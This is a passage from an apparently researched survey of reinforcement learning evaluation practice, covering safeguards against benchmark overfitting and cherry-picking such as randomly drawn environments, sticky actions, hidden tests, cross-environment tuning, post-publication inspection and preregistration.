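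The gains from random rewards still have no agreed explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes them to memorisation shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, but argues that the training data in the paper's own experiments are clean. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis from October 2026, compares clipping, contamination and the general strength of the starting model as explanations. Evidence for the third includes gains on models outside the Qwen family and a calculation that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. The synthesis leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

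These papers are about faulty evaluation, so they are a poor sample of ordinary practice. Even in them, error bars often cover only the variation between repeated tests. Chen's team tested each model ten times and reported a 95% interval, which meets the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks. But the interval does not include variation between training runs.

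## Safeguard: testing on environments the designer has not seen

A researcher who can rerun the test environment at will tends to tune the algorithm or its settings to that environment or, as in the Pendulum example, to alter the environment itself. To prevent at least the tuning, Whiteson and colleagues proposed that a computer draw the exact test environment at random, so that nobody, including the designer, knows it beforehand.

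### Drawing the test from a distribution

They define a *generalised environment* as a pair

G = (Θ, μ),

where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. For every trial, an evaluator draws an environment from Θ and lets the agent learn in it. The agent's score summarises all the trials. In one example from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, the agent has to hold a simulated helicopter near a fixed point in a wind of unknown velocity. The designer can't build in the right response, because the designer doesn't know the wind either.

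Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues also argued for such problem generators in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, saying that many published results came from ad hoc tuning on a few environments.

In the *open* version of the test, everyone knows G. The designer may tune without limit on any number of practice environments drawn from G, and the evaluator then tests the agent on newly drawn ones. This makes it useless to tailor the agent to one particular wind. G is meant to encourage designers to tailor it to the whole range of winds. Because G is public, researchers can compare agents built years apart.

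The weakness is that G may not match the conditions the agent will face. Suppose its writer had little weather data and included winds only up to 10 metres per second, while the real site has gusts of 15. An agent tuned to G may crash there. Whiteson and colleagues call this *uncertainty overfitting*.

The *secret* version guards against it. The designer gets a fixed set of practice environments, while a neutral third party keeps G secret and tests the agent on other environments drawn from G. The designer therefore has to build something that would work under any G that could have produced the practice set. Nobody has to write G down, as long as someone can supply enough environments. The third party can probably keep the secret during a competition, where everyone takes the test at about the same time, but probably not over the years it takes to measure a field's progress.

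A *meta-generalised* environment avoids the need for secrecy by adding a level: H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of generalised environments and τ gives their probabilities. The evaluator draws a G, such as a calm or stormy site, and tests the agent on several winds from that site before drawing another. An agent that has met two storms in a row should expect a third, so H can't be reduced to a single distribution of independent winds. The extra level multiplies the number of runs. If one site takes 100 winds, 30 sites take 3,000 runs per agent.

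### Grids that stretch

To try out the open version, Whiteson and colleagues used Sarsa(λ) with tile coding, the agent that covers the car's position and speed in Mountain Car with overlapping grids. Someone has to tell the program how wide the grids should be. The researchers wrote an adaptive variant that stretches its grids whenever it sees a value outside them and carries over what it has learned. They compared three kinds of agent:

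- One with fixed grids wide enough for every environment in the experiment.
- The adaptive one, with no advance knowledge of the range.
- A "cheater" with fixed grids that exactly fit the current environment.

The researchers built generalised versions of Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. Each environment drawn from these had its own level of random noise, its own distortion of the observations (such as scaling, shifting or inverting), and either a fixed or a random start. They tried 3,024 settings for each kind of agent on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best setting for each kind once in each of 100 new environments.

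The adaptive agent was significantly better than the agent with fixed wide grids on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. A test on a single ordinary Mountain Car would not have shown this advantage, because any designer can look up the range once and type it in.

The experiment also exposed a trap in averaging scores from very different environments. The alternative is to estimate

P(Sₓ > Sᵧ),

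the probability that agent x outscores agent y in the same randomly drawn environment. When the researchers mixed all three tasks together, the adaptive agent with the highest average score was significantly worse by this measure than another adaptive agent, which they had picked by counting pairwise wins.

### Who writes the distribution

The observation ranges varied widely in this experiment, and the adaptive agent was built to cope with that variation. Whiteson and colleagues openly state that the distribution "was designed to yield a comparison favoring the adaptive approach", and they wanted to evaluate the testing method rather than the agent. But a researcher could design a similarly favorable distribution and present it as neutral, and sampling environments from it at random would not prevent this.

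Suppose algorithm A beats B by 10 points in mazes with long corridors and loses by 10 points in mazes with many junctions. If a share p of the distribution consists of long corridors, A's expected lead is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

With p = 0.8, A leads by 6 points. A test on 100 freshly drawn mazes gives a 95% interval of about 4.4 to 7.6, which looks convincing. B's inventor could choose p = 0.2 and get an equally convincing lead for B. Testing on more mazes would narrow both intervals without moving either one towards zero.

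The planted Pendulum would pass in the same way. Its designer could vary the rod's length and weight, test on 100 new pendulums and report another win for DQN. If every pendulum in the family starts at a random angle, DQN avoids the hard part of the task on all of them.

Sampling test environments from a distribution therefore protects against environment overfitting no matter who runs the test, but it protects against cherry planting only if nobody who favours one of the algorithms wrote the distribution. Keeping the distribution secret doesn't remove this condition, because the inventor of an algorithm could still write the distribution that a third party keeps secret. Drawing the distribution from a higher-level distribution H doesn't remove it either, because someone who favours an algorithm could write H.

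Three Reinforcement Learning Competitions used generalised benchmarks before the 2011 paper appeared, and Procgen later used a similar idea with its randomly generated levels. But *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recalls the 2011 proposal and argues that the field is in many ways back where it began, with separate tuning for each environment and hand-picked subsets of environments. It suggests a test that needs less computation, in which each algorithm must use one hyperparameter setting for all the environments. This exposes algorithms that need new settings for every task, but it does not check how the tasks were chosen.

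### Separate games for tuning and testing

Researchers with a fixed suite of games can tune on some games and test on others, as is usual in supervised learning. Castro recommends that the two sets share no games and that algorithms be compared only on the test set. Atari research had a five-game training set for this purpose as early as 2012. Castro writes that the practice has become less common, and papers now often present results on a single set of games.

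The exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge show what a split can reveal, since their lead disappeared on the other hard exploration games.

The split is harder to arrange when the goal is to control a physical machine, because there is no collection of similar machines to practise on. Patterson and colleagues imagine an engineer who gathers simulators that resemble the real system and tunes on those. They wrote in 2023 that nobody had explicitly proposed this, and that researchers would need to understand its pitfalls before it could play the role of cross-validation.

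*Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) came close to this safeguard in a small experiment with SEARL, a method that tunes an agent's hyperparameters while the agent trains. As a baseline, the researchers tuned TD3 on four of five similar tasks, tested the setting with the best average performance on the fifth, and repeated this with each task held out in turn. With ten seeds each, SEARL beat the transferred TD3 settings on three tasks, tied on one and did slightly worse on the other. SEARL used one fixed configuration on all five tasks, so the comparison is fair only if nobody chose that configuration based on those tasks.

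Splitting environments into tuning and test sets also does not prevent planting when one person designs them all. Someone who writes five new environments can tune on two and test on the other three, but all five may share a starting rule that favors their method.

### Tasks made by outsiders

The most direct safeguard is to test on tasks designed by people with no stake in the result. Castro argues that environments should come from outside reinforcement learning, partly to avoid faulty rewards, and that anyone who writes a new benchmark to test one specific ability risks building in their own bias. Atari games such as Phoenix avoid this bias because they were made before DQN and Rainbow existed, so their designers could not have favoured either algorithm.

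The game developers wrote only part of each task. Researchers wrote the software between the agent and the game, including its settings for frame skip and lost lives. For example, people played Pong and Breakout with a paddle controller that moved continuously, but the Arcade Learning Environment reduced this to a few discrete actions.

Testing on games built by outsiders doesn't prevent cherry picking, since rankings depend on which of those games a paper includes. After more than a decade of work on the same suite, algorithm designers also know it very well, so their algorithms may have overfitted to its games even though nobody built the games to favor them.

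This safeguard is still easy to use, and Atari remains one of the most common benchmarks. But it is least available in new areas of research, where researchers need it most. Someone who studies a new kind of robot or memory may find that no outsider has built a suitable task.

### Sticky actions

Atari games are also flawed as tests because they are deterministic. The same moves from the same starting point always lead to the same screen, so a program can get a high score by replaying a memorised list of moves without using the screen as input.

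DQN's inventors made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. This leaves only 31 possible openings, and everything after the opening is still deterministic. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the method also allows strategies whose timing is too exact for any human to reproduce reliably.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced *sticky actions* as a remedy. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised list that switches action k times then comes out exactly as planned with probability

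0.75ᵏ.

With ten switches, the chance is about 6%, and with 50 it is less than one in a million. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move, and people can still play well under these conditions.

According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Machado's team found that sticky actions drastically changed the score of an algorithm that exploits determinism without hurting sturdier learners such as DQN. In tests with the software library *Dopamine* (2018), sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

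Whether randomness applies during training or only during testing affects how results compare. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm for hard exploration games and tested its agents with sticky actions and random waiting at the start. Most competing algorithms also faced randomness throughout training, but Go-Explore did not. The paper discloses this difference, but a reader who saw only the test conditions would think the algorithms had faced the same task.

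Sticky actions are probably the most widely used safeguard in this section. Dopamine turns them on by default, and many Atari studies use the 25% setting. They are also the narrowest, because they defeat memorised action sequences but do not affect which games, rewards or stopping rules a researcher chooses.

### Easier versions of familiar games

Agents trained with sticky actions can still depend on accidental features of a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) trained or collected agents that had learned the original Atari games with sticky actions at 25%, then tested them on altered versions without further training. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of at least 33 games, and most of the variations make the game easier or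 leave its difficulty unchanged.

In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching its opponent. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, which should make little difference to a player who watches the ball. In a variation of Freeway, the cars stop moving, which makes crossing the road trivial.

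The researchers compared agents with more than 120 people on 15 games, using one variation of each game. The people practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before the test. Their scores rose on 13 games and fell on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the algorithms that learn from raw pixels, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games.

The researchers chose those 15 variations from ones on which most agents did badly and people should do well, so the "10 out of 15" result applies only to the selected cases. The broader comparison on 17 games is better evidence, and every type of agent did worse on the variations there too.

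SCoBots, agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, had the smallest overall drop. Changing an object's colour barely affects them because they never see colours. SCoBots came from earlier work by the same team that wrote the test, and sampling can't fix the problem of test designers also having invented the best-performing agents. The team does report that SCoBots and similar agents still failed on most changes to the games' rules.

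HackAtari tests what one trained agent can do without further learning, whereas Whiteson's generalised environment tests the algorithm by letting an agent learn in each new environment. An algorithm could relearn Pong quickly with the lazy opponent even though the scores of its already trained agents collapse. Delfosse and colleagues warn that if the variations become popular, researchers may overfit to them too. Researchers still usually train and test on the same version of a game.

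### Control problems with known answers

A designer can make a new algorithm look good by comparing it with a weak baseline. If a test has a known best possible score, readers can also compare the algorithm with that score, which does not depend on how well anyone tuned a baseline.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, generate such tests by working backwards. They choose the optimal cost first and then calculate how the system must behave for that cost to be optimal. In one dimension, let the next state be

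f(s) + a + noise,

where s is the current state and a is the action. Each step costs Qs² + Ra², and γ is the discount factor. If the lowest possible total cost from state s is to be Ps² plus a constant for the noise, f has to satisfy

(P − Q)s² = H × f(s)², where H = γ / (1/P + γ/R).

With P = 2, Q = R = 1 and γ = 0.9, H is about 0.643 and f(s) = 1.247s. Without any action, the state grows by about a quarter at every step. The best action is −0.802s, which shrinks the state to 0.445s. The cost of this step is s² + 0.643s², and the discounted cost of all later steps is 0.9 × 2 × (0.445s)², or 0.357s². The total is 2s², as planned.

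With more dimensions, many different systems satisfy the equation, and the researchers use this freedom to create whole families. One resembles a jointed robot arm, and the other a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay. They ran five standard algorithms and gave each one the same starting states and the same noise in the tests. The table gives the average shortfall from the optimum as a multiple of the optimal cost, so 0 would be perfect:

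| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

TD3 easily beat the other algorithms in the first column, but its cost was still about 60 times the lowest possible, so none of them came close to solving the task. An ordinary comparison, made without knowing the optimum, would show only TD3's win. These figures are averages of ratios, and a few bad starting states could account for much of their size.

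The first two columns show that, as in Pendulum, whoever sets the starting rule in a generated benchmark can still choose which algorithm wins. TD3 had the best average with varied starts, although its interval overlaps PPO's. With a fixed start, PPO was far ahead of TD3.

Ibrahim and colleagues were not promoting any of the five algorithms, so planting is less of a concern. But PPO and A2C got substantially more training than the others on the vehicle task, which explains part of PPO's lead. The method also covers only systems with quadratic costs and simple random noise, so good performance on them may not carry over to other problems. The generator is public but too recent to have become a standard.

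### Tasks built from published papers

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, November 2026) applies some of these safeguards to machine learning research in general. It describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 environments that AI agents built from published papers without human review. Another AI agent then tries to beat a paper's method, starting either from the method's code or from the problem alone.

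One design rule is that the builders must be able to state the problem without referring to the paper's method. The scoring program may not use the method's code, and the researchers' check is that deleting that code must not change the evaluation scores. A second rule requires hidden tests as difficult as the visible ones. The system adds them only after locking the competing agent's method, so the agent can't tune to them.

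The researchers tested AI agents on ten of the environments that take less compute. In 8% of the attempts that started from the paper's code, and 5% of those that started from the problem alone, the agent beat the paper's method in the visible tests but did worse than it in the hidden ones. Anyone who relied on the visible tests would have reported progress in these cases. The figures exclude attempts in which the agent still beat the paper's method in the hidden tests, but by a smaller margin. The hidden tests make up only half of the leaderboard score, and the other half comes from the visible tests, which the agents could tune on.

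The first rule would not catch a planted task, because "Swing up a rod that starts at a random angle" is a complete problem statement that never mentions DQN. The builders also keep the paper's research question and kind of evaluation, and the paper's method has to beat its baselines where the builders can rebuild them. Any bias toward the paper's method in the original task can therefore survive the conversion.

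The tilt does little harm in Scientist World, because it favours the human researchers' method, and the AI agents still beat that method in 74% of the attempts that started from the problem alone. It would matter much more if the same environments were used to compare the paper's method with older ones.

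## Safeguard: fixing the design before seeing the results

Hidden or randomly drawn environments keep researchers from tuning to the test, but researchers can still look through the results afterwards and decide what the experiment was about. Patterson and colleagues list this practice, called HARKing ("hypothesis after results known"), among the field's common errors. A researcher runs an experiment without predicting anything, then looks for a measure on which the new algorithm leads. If there is none, they run the experiment again, perhaps in other environments, until the algorithm wins.

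Five measures, four groups of environments and three training lengths give 60 ways to compare two algorithms. If the algorithms are equally good, 60 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one "significant" difference about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Real comparisons overlap, so the true probability is lower, but still far above 5%. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons (a Bonferroni correction) would require p < 0.0008, but readers can apply it only if they know about all 60 comparisons.

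Checking a finding in other ways on the same data does little to show whether it is real. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives an example from a US survey that assigned ID numbers at random. People with odd numbers were about 11 percentage points more likely to read horoscopes (p < 0.01), and the gap barely changed after controlling for other variables. Testing for the gap in new data could reveal that it arose by chance.

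Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to settle the setup first and write down the expected outcome, for example that the new algorithm will need fewer steps to reach its first positive reward.

### One setting for every environment

A researcher who tunes an algorithm separately for each environment gets a new chance to pick a lucky setting every time. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, allow only one choice per algorithm. Their benchmark has four steps:

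1. Run every setting of every algorithm a few times (three, for example) in every environment.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average over all environments.
4. Run that setting many more times, perhaps 100 per environment, and report those runs.

The common scale pools all scores from one environment, across all algorithms, settings and runs. A score's new value is the share of the pool below it, so 0.25 means the score is higher than a quarter of the pool.

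To measure reliability, the researchers trained four algorithms 250 times with every setting in six small environments. They treated these results as the truth and drew small samples from them to simulate 10,000 papers. When the simulated papers tuned each algorithm separately for each environment, they often ranked the algorithms wrongly:

| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
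|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With the new benchmark, three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final scores were enough to get the overall order right in all 10,000 simulated papers. This took 1,762 hours of processor time, against 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs. The comparison slightly favors the benchmark, because its perfect record is for an average over six environments, while the table counts errors in single environments, where the benchmark's rankings were less consistent.

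DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked reliable when tuned for each environment, but with one setting shared across all six, it did worse than random moves in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

When the researchers tuned settings on two randomly chosen environments and tested on all six, the rankings varied widely, even with 100 tuning runs per setting. This casts doubt on the advice to tune on a few Atari games and test on the others, although these six tasks may differ from one another more than Atari games do.

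They then used the benchmark to compare drifting exploration noise with independent Gaussian noise for DDPG on the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, and found no meaningful difference. In the re-examination of SAC, DDPG had improved after changes to both its noise and its other settings, so the other settings probably explain most of that improvement.

The benchmark leaves the choice of environments open, and its common scale also allows a subtler kind of cherry picking. Suppose algorithms A and B score 10 and 8 in one environment, and 3 and 9 in another. With only these two in the pool, they tie. Add an algorithm C that scores 9 and 1, and A leads B by 0.50 to 0.33. If C scores 1 and 5 instead, B leads by the same margin. The choice of a third algorithm can therefore decide which of the other two wins, so researchers should also fix the list of competitors in advance.

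### Charging an algorithm for its tuning

In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) wanted the score to include the effort of tuning. In their extreme example of what happens otherwise, a designer declares every parameter of the policy to be a hyperparameter. Tuning can then find the best policy before the test begins, and the "algorithm" gets a perfect score without learning anything.

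The researchers therefore accept only *complete* algorithms, which need no input beyond basic facts about the environment, such as the number of actions. A complete algorithm may tune itself, but only within the time allowed for a run, and it can't carry anything over to the next. To make existing algorithms complete, the researchers drew the hyperparameters at random from fixed ranges at the start of every run. An algorithm that works with only a few settings will then fail in most runs.

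They score algorithm i against a reference algorithm k by

Pr(a run of k scores no higher than a run of i).

One way to combine scores across environments is to take the weights from the equilibrium of a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to make the score as high as possible, and the other picks the environment and the reference algorithm to make it as low as possible. This is meant to keep anyone from gaining by filling a suite with near-copies of a favourable task.

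They ran 11 versions of standard algorithms 10,000 times each in 15 small environments, for a total of 1.65 million runs. Versions of Sarsa(λ) and Q(λ) that adjust their own step size did best, scoring 0.46 and 0.44. The third-best algorithm scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. Even with so many runs, the nine lower algorithms were statistically indistinguishable. All the algorithms did nearly as well as possible with good settings, so an ordinary comparison of tuned algorithms would have hidden the leaders' advantage.

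The method's weak point is the choice of hyperparameter ranges. Suppose an algorithm works with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. If step sizes are sampled only from that range, every run succeeds. If they are sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 1, about one run in six succeeds. Inventors usually know a good range for their own algorithm but may have to guess for the others. Patterson and colleagues also point out that the method depends on someone choosing a sensible distribution. PPO's last place may be partly due to its ranges, and to the use of simple linear functions instead of its usual neural networks.

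### An inspector who draws new tasks

Selective reporting can also be addressed after publication. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) analyses the case where a reporter tries a new machine learning algorithm on many data sets and publishes only some of the results. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning environments.

Assume that the algorithm is no improvement at all, so its gains over the old one vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reporter who may publish a single result out of N will find a significant one with probability

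1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ,

or 64% with 20 data sets. The obvious remedy is to require more results, but Komiyama and Maehara prove that this makes matters worse. As long as the reporter can leave out somewhat more than half, a false claim becomes easier as the numbers grow. The best ten of 30 worthless results average about 1.06, and a significance test on ten results requires only 0.52 (1.645/√10). The best 100 of 300 average about 1.09, and the test requires only 0.16.

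A stricter test could assume that the reporter chose the most favorable results. But this test would require knowing how many data sets the reporter tried, and it would reject many real but modest improvements.

Komiyama and Maehara instead propose an inspector, who draws fresh data sets at random after publication and computes

Z = (published average − fresh average) / √(1/n + 1/m),

where n and m are the numbers of published and fresh data sets. If the published average is 1.06 and the fresh one is 0, with ten data sets each, Z is about 2.4. Without selection, a value that high would occur less than 1% of the time. Their theorem says, in plain terms, that an inspector who tests as many data sets as the reporter published will very probably catch a false claim, provided that reporters have to claim some minimum improvement. The minimum can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with many published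 results it can be very small.

One test of this used 66 real data sets, on which gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on average. A reporter who published only the five best data sets for logistic regression could claim the opposite with p ≈ 0.0026. An inspector who drew five data sets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

The inspector needs a pool of environments to draw from. For a paper on Atari, that could be the games it left out, but a new kind of robot task may have no such pool. The inspector would also miss planting, just as a random draw of test environments does. Someone also has to do the inspections, and Komiyama and Maehara acknowledge that researchers get less credit for replicating results than for new ones.

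*Post hoc* checks seem to work less well for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a model's decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that selected explanations can look like ordinary variation even to outsiders who know a lot about how they were produced, and therefore argues for rules set beforehand. This is compatible with Komiyama and Maehara's conclusion, because their inspector can compare the published sample with a random one.

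### Paired seeds and deliberate handicaps

Some rules make an honest comparison cheaper or more convincing. One is to give both algorithms the same luck, for example the same random starting positions in each run, and analyse the difference between the paired scores. If both algorithms' scores have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the researcher needs half as many runs as with unpaired seeds. Patterson and colleagues warn that giving two agents the same seed number is not enough to pair their runs, because a larger network uses more random numbers during setup, so the agents may start in different places. They recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment.

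Pairing runs by seed may help less with deep networks, where a small early difference changes all the data an agent sees later. Researchers can also keep only the pairs that favour one algorithm, unless they fixed the list of seeds beforehand.

Patterson and colleagues also suggest handicapping one's own method, such as by giving it a smaller network than its rivals. If it still wins, its advantage under equal conditions should be at least as large. The FastTD3 paper similarly kept a reward tuned for PPO. But this only works if the change really is a handicap. Data-Efficient Rainbow, for example, used a smaller network than the original Rainbow and did better in short training. A planted task may also help the favoured method by more than the handicap hurts it.

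### Registering the plan and publishing every run

In many sciences, the standard protection against forming hypotheses after seeing the results is *preregistration*, publishing the plan before the study begins. Undark's *Stats Experts Plead* reports that the American Statistical Association wants researchers to report findings whatever their outcome, and that its representative Wasserstein also wants them to publish their planned methods in advance.

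Registering the plan in advance works well for a drug trial, because recruiting patients takes a long time and many people know when the trial started. A simulated run may take minutes on the researcher's own computer. Someone could run ten games, choose the best three, register those three and run them again. The public record would show when the plan was registered but not when the first run took place. Researchers could partly fix this by registering a list of games and using a later public lottery draw to choose among them.

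Preregistration also protects only the decisions that have not yet been made. The researcher in the Pendulum example could spend months editing the task, register the final version, and then follow the plan exactly.

Publishing every run, including those used for tuning, would let readers count the attempts. Jordan and colleagues note that researchers already collect these runs but report only the tuned ones, which show "what an algorithm can achieve not what it is likely to achieve". They recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores. But readers can't tell whether the published record is complete. As the paper on explanations points out, successfully repeating a stated procedure does not prove that its inventors tried nothing else.

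Conferences rely on checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors about error bars, the choice of hyperparameters, and whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments. The last question comes closest to addressing selective reporting, but it relies on authors' own answers.

There are few good figures on compliance, but preregistration seems to be rare in reinforcement learning. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous methods, which are complicated and expensive. In the cybersecurity survey described earlier, more than half of the papers did not discuss repeated training runs.

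### Should researchers rank algorithms at all?

The proposals so far try to fix benchmarks with better statistics and stricter rules. Jordan worked on one such fix in 2020, but by 2024 he and his co-authors had come to doubt that researchers had the resources for rigorous benchmarking.

The study ran each of eight algorithms in each of 14 small environments about 334,000 times, some 37 million runs in all, and used the results to simulate smaller experiments. With equal weights for all environments, 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true score too often unless an experiment used about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. The game-based weights gave valid intervals from far fewer seeds, but the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. At 100 seeds, the average width was 0.18 with the game-based weights and 0.15 with equal weights, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Finding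 the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more.

Many highly cited papers use between one and five seeds, so running 100 would multiply their costs by 20 or more. Based on the earlier estimate for Rainbow, running one algorithm on 57 Atari games with 100 seeds would cost between $1.1 million and $3.6 million.

Jordan and colleagues therefore argue that benchmark results should not be the sole evidence for an idea. They want researchers to do more *scientific testing*, Hooker's term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and only 51 contained such tests. They would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jordan, 2023) had proposed that scientific testing replace performance comparisons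 as the main kind of experiment.

Castro, who favours game-by-game analysis over aggregate scores, likewise wants researchers to test hypotheses instead of claiming superiority. In a section titled "Ranking algorithms (maybe don't)", Patterson and colleagues argue that no experiment could show one algorithm to be better in general, because nobody has defined the full range of problems.

Defenders of benchmarks have a good answer on cost. The large numbers come from trying to find the best of several algorithms that perform similarly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two algorithms in one environment, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

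12 × (σ / d)²

runs of each. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 12 runs. A study that needs 1,000 is looking for a difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation, which few users would care about. In the simulations by Jordan and colleagues, it was also easier to find the winner when the algorithms were far apart, and adding environments reduced the uncertainty.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the summary statistic. About ten runs per game were enough for the interquartile mean on Atari 100k, but Jordan and colleagues chose the ordinary mean because it includes rare failures. Someone who needs a dependable algorithm has good reason to run the extra seeds that the ordinary mean requires.

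The two sides also overlap, since Adam White and Martha White co-wrote both the 2024 argument against relying on benchmarks and the cross-environment benchmark. They disagree mostly about how much a paper may claim from a ranking and which experiments deserve the most effort. The critics seem right on the first point, because five seeds on a few games can't support a claim that an algorithm is better in general. But a practitioner choosing an algorithm still needs comparisons, and an explanation of why each one works may not show which is better for the job.

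### Can an explanatory test be planted?

Another advantage of a shared benchmark is that the inventor of a new algorithm usually did not write it. Explanatory tests often use small tasks that the researcher designs, which leaves more room for cherry planting.

The example in *Position* shows how this could happen. Jordan and colleagues built a grid of four rooms with two goals, one worth 5 points and ten steps from the start, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps away. They asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits. Some agents received a bonus for rare actions, and others began episodes in rarely visited squares. The measure was

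√(Σ (v(s) − v*(s))²),

where v(s) is the reward the agent can expect from square s, v*(s) is the best it could expect, and the sum covers every square. Over 100 runs of each method, agents that started in varied places came closer to the best behaviour across the grid. None came very close, and the researchers suggested a fixed step size as a possible cause to test next.

This measure counts squares that an ordinary agent seldom reaches, so it favours methods that start agents there. That is fair for the question they openly set out to answer. Using the same experiment to claim that varied starts are the best way to explore in general would be cherry planting, much like the random starts that helped DQN on Pendulum.

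Castro's warning about experimenter bias therefore also applies to explanatory tests. He prefers to extend familiar benchmarks, for example by hiding part of the Atari screen to study agents with incomplete information. This keeps the game's original rewards and levels, although the researcher still decides what to hide.

A better protection is to test an explanation where it predicts a loss or a tie. In the corridor with a fixed start and no time limit, an agent that moves at random needs N² steps on average to reach a goal N squares away, and a systematic explorer needs N. If this explains the explorer's lead, the random mover should need 25 steps at a distance of 5, 100 at 10 and 400 at 20, and the two should tie at a distance of 1. An inventor can easily find one corridor length where an algorithm does well, but arranging the whole pattern is much harder. Anyone who doubts the explanation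 can build a corridor of 40 squares and see whether the random mover takes about 1,600 steps.
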